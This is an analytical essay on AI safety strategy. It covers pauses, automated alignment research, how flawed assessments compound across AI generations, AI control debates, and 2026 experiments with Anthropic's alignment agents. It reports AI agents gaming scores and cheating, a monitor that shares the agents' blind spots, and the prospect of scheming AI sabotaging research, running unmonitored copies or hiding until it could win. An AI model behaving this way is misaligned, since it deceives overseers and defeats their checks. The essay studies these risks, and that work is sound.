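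Enhancing human researchers would also require far more restraint in AI development than automating alignment research would. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, expects that enhancing biological brains would take more than a decade. The enhanced people would still have to do the research at human speed. Emulated brains could work much faster, but he thinks the technology is far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

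Enhanced people might not be safe either. Carlsmith suspects that people feel comfortable with human motives largely because no individual has had an easy way to take over the world. Someone far more intelligent than everyone else might have one.

### How long could a pause last?

Carlsmith thinks a large group of committed countries could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. They could control computing power because very few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide.

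Better algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with them a little over two years after they paused. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. In the race example, either project could overtake the leaders during a six-year pause, but neither would catch up during a pause of 1.2 years.

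That is a strong argument for pausing late, but by then the secret project might have AIs doing research too. If they made its work on algorithms five times as fast, the project would catch up in about five months, even with a tenth of the computing power. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow such research, since it would have fewer people and less computing power for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

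A pause also needs rules for ending it. Inside one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and decide whether the next system is safe enough to build. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and each government would expect them to pass on what they learned. A treaty that stops everything avoids this problem but leaves less room for the AI-assisted safety research that the pause is meant to allow.

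Carlsmith objects to demanding near-certainty of safety before work resumes, because other dangers to humanity continue during a pause. He estimates that these carry roughly a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and thinks each of the first few years of a pause would easily lower the risk from AI by more than that. He also fears that the power needed to enforce a worldwide pause could become too concentrated, or that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian rivals.

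Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries could keep an agreement to slow down, although people often assume that each would gain by cheating. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country does better to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. If the rival sees things the same way, each wants to do what the other does, so an agreement could last once both trusted it.

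A government that doesn't believe in the risk would race anyway. The example therefore makes agreement look possible without making it look easy.

### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop even if rivals continued. Critics cited this decision in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The decision weakens the hope that a leading developer will pause on its own when necessary.

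By September, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He was describing the same race as Carlsmith. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning at the time.

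The events of February and September are compatible. A company that refuses to stop alone may still be willing to slow down if everyone else does, as in Carlsmith's example of the two countries. It could also offer to slow down because it expects nobody to accept.

In November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little human involvement. Such a limit would act directly on the capabilities loop. Mowshowitz complains, however, that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for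 it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits tied to a shared measure of model intelligence (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The measure is perplexity (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. A shared measure would make it easier to agree on where the frontier is. It would not show how far the safety range extends, and it might miss abilities that a model gains later through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress.

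The companies may need such limits soon. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. A model that is hard to contain in a test is still far from being able to disempower humanity, and Mills's sources are anonymous. But the sweet spot depends on containment, so if these accounts are right, the companies may be nearer to its upper edge than their safety measures allow for.

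Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and look like restraint, but it would do little to slow the capabilities loop, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It could make matters worse if outside safety researchers lost access to the best tools.

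Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security, a small but real example of restraint because it delayed development and not only release. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Several employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Meanwhile, frontier AI development is accelerating. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025.

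## How flawed safety research postpones the catastrophe

Safety research can fall behind without anyone noticing. If a company's AI produces alignment research that looks sound but isn't, the company will think it can safely build more powerful systems than it really can.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth says he thinks AI will most likely kill everyone through a mistake of this kind. In his scenario, a company builds early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that is superficially good but wrong. The team can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could be fatal. It also has little intuition for the problem because it has only worked on near-term AI. The team decides it has a solution, and the company applies it and lets the AI improve itself. If anyone notices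 the mistake, it is by then too late to correct it.

Wentworth lists several variations. The AI may flatter the team with clever arguments that its favourite ideas will work. The researchers may ask the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it is safe, and get arguments with fatal gaps, because it is easier to find an argument that convinces these particular people than to solve the problem. The company may implement a simplified version of a good solution, or keep the team mainly for show. Somebody may also examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its research can still be wrong.

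Wentworth also doubts that what people learn from early systems will carry over to later ones. If developers reach superintelligence by letting a model reason for vastly longer than models do now, its written reasoning would resemble the records of a whole society and be far too long for anyone to read. Spot checks wouldn't help much, because the words could have little to do with the reasoning's effects. He compares this to a charity whose staff constantly discuss reducing poverty while its work often has entirely different effects.

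This scenario is hypothetical but plausible. It doesn't require the AI to be malicious, and several of its steps are things large organisations ordinarily do when they are in a hurry.

### Sabotage or honest error?

Shlegeris works on AI control, which aims to lower early risk. He accepts that Wentworth has described the field's main limitations fairly. But he thinks it is "quite robustly good" to stop early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and that anyone who wants to ignore deliberate subversion should have to explain why. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of the field, although most work so far has been on preventing sudden disasters, which are technically simpler to study.

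Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not yet argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. If Shlegeris is right, much of the bad research in Wentworth's story could be sabotage by the AI.

A commenter asked whether techniques for getting good research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on alignment. Another replied that it depends on the technique. If a technique only stops a scheming AI from sabotaging its work, it speeds up capabilities research only where the AI would have sabotaged that too. Better ways of checking an honest AI's work would help both kinds of research. This is a problem for people who share Wentworth's priorities, because reducing slop may speed up dangerous AI more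 than preventing sabotage would.

### Each generation helps to certify the next

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make a more detailed case for the same danger. They assume throughout that the AI doing the research is not scheming.

One plan for automating alignment research uses a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 works with human researchers to find out whether Agent 1 would scheme. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. People hand over more of the work as the agents improve. The hope is that if each step is small, each agent will be able to do the research that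 the next one requires.

This chain could fail because Agent 0 is scheming after all, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, developers at least know that they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third case, in which the assessment is wrong but everyone believes it.

Researchers have to assess the next agent's motives and also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its work, because that agent will help to assess its own successor. If nobody could check its research, they could not rely on its assessment of the successor, even if the agent meant well.

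Scientific fields can recover from a lot of bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because people kept testing the idea, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment can lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

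### Research that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues borrow from Leike a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Fuzzy tasks lack such standards, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can easily recognize a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge, which Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise".

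Alignment research involves many judgment calls because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they run honesty tests in artificial settings, study models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and look for warning signs inside the network. Then they have to decide how much the results reveal about what the AI would do in the real world. Capabilities researchers usually have an easier time, since they can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust the training.

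Even work that looks well defined involves judgement. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the transcript and what to report. At first, people will make the most important judgements, including whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Later, agents may invent the research methods and write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reading its grantees' reports. If an agent devises a flawed measure of alignment at that stage, every project that tries to improve the score will inherit the flaw.

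### When ten studies are worth only one

People can also reach the wrong conclusion by badly combining research that contains no mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they provide much less assurance than they seem to.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent has a dangerous fault. Ten studies look for it. Each misses a real fault half the time, and none ever raises a false alarm. All ten find nothing. If their errors are independent, the chance that they would all miss a real fault is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, and by Bayes' rule the remaining chance of a fault is

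0.2 × 0.5^10 / (0.2 × 0.5^10 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%.

If their errors are fully shared, either all the studies miss the fault or none do. Ten passes are then worth no more than one, and the remaining chance is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The results are the same in both cases, but the danger is more than 450 times as great in the second. Real research would lie in between, and even a little overlap in the studies' errors is enough to increase the danger greatly. In the middle row of the table, there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption would make every study miss a real fault, and otherwise the errors are independent.

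| How the errors are related | Chance of a fault after 10 passes | Chance of a fault after 100 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 5% chance of a shared blind spot | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Fully shared | 11% | 11% |

When alignment research may have a blind spot, more research of the same kind eventually adds almost nothing, and even another 90 studies barely reduce the danger. This is a serious problem for automated alignment research, because its main attraction is that AI can do so much of it.

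Some overlaps between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others are well hidden. The errors in a group of papers can be related even when any two of them, taken alone, are unrelated. Overlaps can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once. Developers could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice.

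Forecasters and safety engineers also have difficulty combining pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Engineers sometimes draw a network of these dependencies and calculate the overall probability from it. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, but a network can only include the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Human researchers make all these kinds of mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI mistakes will be harder to find.

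Companies train AI to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check for this mistake.

Another reason is that copies of the same model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and struggle to trace how the results are related. Finally, the right way to align superintelligence may depend on arguments that humans can't follow at all.

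Training for approval is the most convincing of these reasons, because a similar failure happens in simpler settings. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving, one of the paper's authors, said that a program trained to play Go against a single weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but then loses badly to strong players. His own game got worse in the same way when he played too many weak opponents. An AI that learns to satisfy a fallible reviewer could likewise get better at pleasing the reviewer while getting worse at research.

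It is unclear how often this would happen. Current models cheat on some tasks and claim to have finished work that they haven't, but people still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The argument is about harder work that AI has only begun to do.

### A small risk repeated ten times

If, for illustration, each generation of AI has a 2% chance of a catastrophic failure that its assessment missed, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, even though each assessment might look reassuring.

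Overconfidence also builds up along the chain. Suppose every generation starts with a 20% chance of a fault, passes ten studies, and causes a catastrophe if it is faulty. Developers who assume the studies' errors are independent will estimate a 99.8% chance of getting through ten generations without a catastrophe. If the errors within each set of studies are fully shared, the actual chance is 31%.

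These figures assume that the generations fail independently. If one hidden flaw determined whether they all failed, the 2% risk would apply only once and the chance of survival would be 98%. Shared errors can therefore help across generations, even though they are harmful within a single assessment. But relying on this would be unwise, because every generation is a new system and can fail in new ways.

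The risk per generation is also unlikely to stay the same. Irving says that if the early models are good enough, each might give its successor slightly better guidance than it received, so that the models settle into good behaviour. Otherwise, small faults could grow as each generation passes them on. The chance of surviving ten generations is 91% if the 2% risk falls by a fifth with each generation, and 58% if it rises by a fifth. Irving doesn't know which to expect, and all the evidence so far comes from models that people can still supervise.

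According to Wentworth, people have to make the first generation of AI safe and also get it to make the second generation solve the right problem, and so on for each later generation. He thinks this requires far more than good behaviour from the first system.

### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would first automate the alignment research that people can test with experiments, and use it to find better ways to check conceptual work. Better ways are needed because people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone, as in philosophy or politics.

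He gives two ways this could work. People can judge research by examining the work itself or how it was produced. With a human colleague they usually do both, since they read the paper and have reason to think its author was trying to do good work. With AI they have much less of the second kind of evidence. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments to find which review methods catch the most errors. They could also study AI's internal workings and its behavior on tasks people can check, to learn when to trust it on tasks they can't.

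Carlsmith also points out that the first goal is research as good as that of top human experts, which should be much easier to check than the work of a superintelligence. He is probably right that this would help a lot. But he acknowledges that someone would still have to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. This is also the step where Bowkis and colleagues expect people to misjudge how the evidence fits together.

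A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises the more basic objection that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, no matter how much effort goes into alignment. Capabilities researchers can measure their success by something as simple as revenue, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers ultimately have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty.

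Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic still. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he defends his original plan of first building a trustworthy AI researcher that is about as capable as a human. He argues that people will be able to read and understand its work because it is in their own field.

Leike admits that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although they devoted much of that year's oversight research to them. But he thinks researchers can get around the problem. If AI has poor taste in research, they can let it try many ideas, pick out the interesting results, and have models repeat those results many times. Repetition protects well against flukes but does little against shared mistakes, because 100 studies with the same blind spot are hardly better than ten.

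Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, makes a similar objection to Leike's post in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. Pfau argues that human science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A field staffed by copies of one model would lose much of this protection. People also can't simply separate out the fuzzy judgements and check them, because an agent makes dozens whenever it writes a program or decides what to plot.

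Leike replied that most of these small judgements don't matter much. He added that for some time people will still review the important results and can correct shared errors as they find them. This is a fair answer for errors that people can find, but the paper is about errors that reviewers would miss.

A more cautious approach is to automate only work that has an objective test. Researchers at Anthropic consider it comparatively safe to let AI fix failures such as deception or vulnerability to jailbreaks, which already have public benchmarks. Each experiment then no longer needs a fallible reviewer, but somebody still has to judge whether a better score means a safer system.

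### Two remedies and their limits

If people can't judge the hardest research, they might train AI on something easier and rely on what it learns carrying over to new tasks (generalisation). For example, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing better ones. But this training can be no better than the tests it uses. To find out whether the skill has carried over, people would have to judge the new tests, which they couldn't do in the first place.

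Irving saw generalisation fail when he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Reed, who was interviewing him, suggested that a more capable model wouldn't make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve as models do, but he thinks companies rely on it too much.

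The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people to supervise AI. A system might break a difficult question into easier ones, or two AIs might debate the answer in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, such as how much one experiment reveals about the next agent. They also argue that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when each is uncertain and their errors are related.

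Debate has a further weakness. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win by making a long, complicated argument with an error that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could demand to know what. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem of "obfuscated arguments", and he expects it could affect every form of scalable oversight once AI is beyond human supervision.

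Irving has since cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments. Its founders hope the combination will filter out more false progress than either could alone. They also plan to have models check their work against models from a different family. This is a sensible response to shared errors, because a proof and an experiment are less likely to go wrong for the same reason. In the example of the ten studies with fully shared errors, one independent study that found nothing would cut the remaining risk from 11% to 6%, while another 90 studies with the same shared errors would leave it at 11%. Even so, the founders are not confident that automated research will succeed in time, whether or not the AI is scheming.

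Researchers can at least measure how well a review method works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. They also propose giving agents research problems that people have solved since the agents' training data ended, so that the right answers are known. Such tests would show which mistakes reviewers miss today, but not which ones they will miss when the research is much harder.

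### Would small disasters be useful warnings?

Flawed research is dangerous partly because nothing visibly goes wrong until it is too late. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that successful safety measures could have the same effect. Kulveit argues that society already has many defences against a takeover, and that in most cases where a company's restraints would stop a misaligned AI, those defences would have stopped it anyway, after a moderately large accident that alarmed everyone. With the restraints in place, the accident never happens, and the next AI to escape is more capable.

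Kulveit compares the restraints to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the worst ones. People feel safe and build houses close to the river, so a very large flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam. Kulveit also cites aviation, where companies often knew about dangers but governments acted only after people died. Kulveit expects that an AI company that stopped an escape would announce only that its safety systems had worked as designed. The news in November 2026 about internal models that were hard to contain somewhat supports this, since it came from anonymous employees.

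One commenter replied that catching an AI misbehaving is also evidence, and that it would be odd if the best way to get evidence were to stop looking for it. The commenter also expects few useful accidents, because a useful one would have to be bad enough to frighten people but carry very little risk of a takeover. An AI that wants power would do better to sabotage research secretly, run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, or wait until it could win. Outsiders would notice none of this, so without restraints there might be no warning.

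Kulveit disagrees, because hiding is difficult and even quite clever AI may make mistakes when it tries. Kulveit would prefer any accidents to involve less capable systems.

The dispute depends largely on how much difference a private warning makes. Suppose, for illustration, that without restraints there is a 3% early risk and a 30% chance of a public accident, which would lower the late risk from 40% to 30%. The chance of survival is then 61.1% by the two-stage formula. If restraints cut the early risk to 1% but also cut the chance of a public accident to 10%, survival falls slightly, to 60.4%. Now suppose that in the 20% of cases where restraints prevent a public accident, the company catches the AI and reports it, and that this lowers the late risk half as much as a public accident would. Survival then rises to 61.4%. Rules that force companies to disclose such incidents could therefore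 turn restraints from slightly harmful to slightly helpful.

Another commenter objected that it "seems naïvely evil" to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit answered that nobody was proposing to cause accidents on purpose. The commenter hadn't meant that, but thought it was bad enough to refuse to protect people because they might later become careless.

A more general version of the argument applies to almost any safety measure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so the friend should refuse. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, then measures that only postpone the first failure make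 the outcome worse. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent the failure altogether. First, safety always depends on fallible people and devices. Second, it has to be almost perfect to prevent damage, which takes no precision to cause. Third, even if AI strengthens protection as much as it strengthens the danger, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a very powerful system could cause a catastrophe in a single moment when protection falls behind.

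These are reasons to expect a failure, but the argument also assumes that postponing the first failure won't give people enough time to make AI permanently safe, and that an early failure would do some good. AI companies might carry on after an early accident, in which case the world would suffer both the small disaster and the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and people can save only the village. Obviously they should save it, even though the first attack will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI may be different, because an early disaster could make later ones less likely, and because AI that seems safe could attract more money and bring the final catastrophe forward.

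## What has been measured so far

So far, most figures for early and late risk have been guesses or invented examples. In 2026 researchers began to measure some of the quantities behind them. Anthropic tested how well AI agents do alignment research, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and several teams investigated what AI agents did when they could reach the real internet during tests.

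### Nine agents on one well-defined problem

Anthropic published the earlier of its two experiments in April 2026. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would get if it trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap.

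Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and they recovered 97%. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days at $150 an hour would cost almost as much, before computing costs. But the agents recovered about four times as much of the gap in fewer days, and a company can start another nine agents whenever it likes.

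The 97% probably overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit as many solutions for scoring as they wanted and keep whatever scored well, including by luck. Applying their methods to other tasks is a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding problems, which was still double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the model worse at coding.

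The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one idea and suspect their simple implementation was at fault, so this is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work on production models. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they work with. The strong model in the main experiment had only four billion parameters, and a method that works only on that model would not improve safety.

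The agents also tried to game the score. On the maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. People could recognise this cheating because they knew how an honest solution should work, and they would have more trouble with research where nobody knows that.

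One smaller result bears on the danger that copies of one model will share blind spots. When the nine agents started without different directions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the people had. Just giving each agent its own vague starting point largely fixed this.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

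In August, Chen and colleagues moved from one research problem to ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing a training method, then train a small open model with it for about half an hour. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method itself.

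The researchers measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, they scored a method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if any one share is low. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge or its ability to do maths and follow instructions.

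According to a summary by Anthropic, the agents found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, although most of the larger models were tiny compared with the leading ones.

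Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to see how it performed and improve it, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If 150 methods each closed exactly half the gap, and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the method with the highest score would appear to close about 63%.

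The participants may also not represent the field's strongest researchers, who might have had more time and better reasons to try hard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This is impressive, but it may be due more to the problem than to the agents' ability. When a task has a reliable score and each attempt takes half an hour, agents can make up for not knowing which ideas are good by trying many of them.

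In the trial closest to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the two are close in ability. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 5 because it chose its training data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

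A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Others either built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. If the monitor missed half the cheating, the rate would be almost 5%. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model's plans to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models.

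### From better scores to a lower late risk

Neither experiment measured late risk. Both show that AI can find ways to improve a score that people trust, but they don't show how much of the late risk comes from faults that such scores detect. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise work that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of delayed catastrophe is 40%, and that automated research removes 80% of the risk from measurable failures but none of the rest.

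| Part of the late risk from measurable failures | Late risk afterwards | Break-even early risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 points | 16% | 29% |
| 20 points | 24% | 21% |
| 10 points | 32% | 12% |
| 2 points | 38.4% | 2.6% |

The agents succeed equally well in every row, but it would be worth accepting a risk of near-term catastrophe of more than 25% in the first row and almost none in the last. No experiment has yet shown which row is closest to the truth.

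Progress on measurable failures could also help with the rest. If agents take over the well-defined work, human researchers can spend more time on the vague problems that need their judgement. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train AI to judge research that people struggle to evaluate. That would be a breakthrough, but the April result doesn't establish it, because the agents' best method lost half its benefit when it was applied to coding instead of chat.

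Chen and colleagues also give reasons progress may slow. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent can make dozens of half-hour attempts in 48 hours, but only one that takes two days. Capabilities researchers may keep getting faster feedback, which would widen the gap between safety and capabilities. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

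The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested for sabotage directly by giving four Claude models safety research to do and opportunities to undermine it. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. This is reassuring about those models, but it can't rule out rare sabotage. Even 100 runs without sabotage would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. A model that recognised the test might also behave better than usual.

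### How much faster capabilities are improving

The best evidence on the speed of capabilities research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

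The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speedup in the improvement of Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

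*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI's help alone would have raised the pace by about 80%.

Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That safety concern is legitimate, but the redactions also suit Anthropic's commercial interests. METR did say where its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers don't have to guess.

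The result surprised some experienced forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, so people outside the companies may notice it late.

The effect on researchers is probably much larger than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) gives in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each normally contributes half the progress, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power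 for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, so a gain of two to three times needs four to nine times as much effective labour.

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but staff impressions are weak evidence, and other plausible assumptions would give a very different result.

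Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for safety research. A tenfold increase in labour might speed up safety research more than capabilities research if safety research needs fewer large experiments, or much less if the main delay is people deciding whether the results mean anything. In the earlier race example, if capabilities research went twice as fast, safety research would have to go five times as fast to finish in time.

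### A threshold near the measured value

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause.

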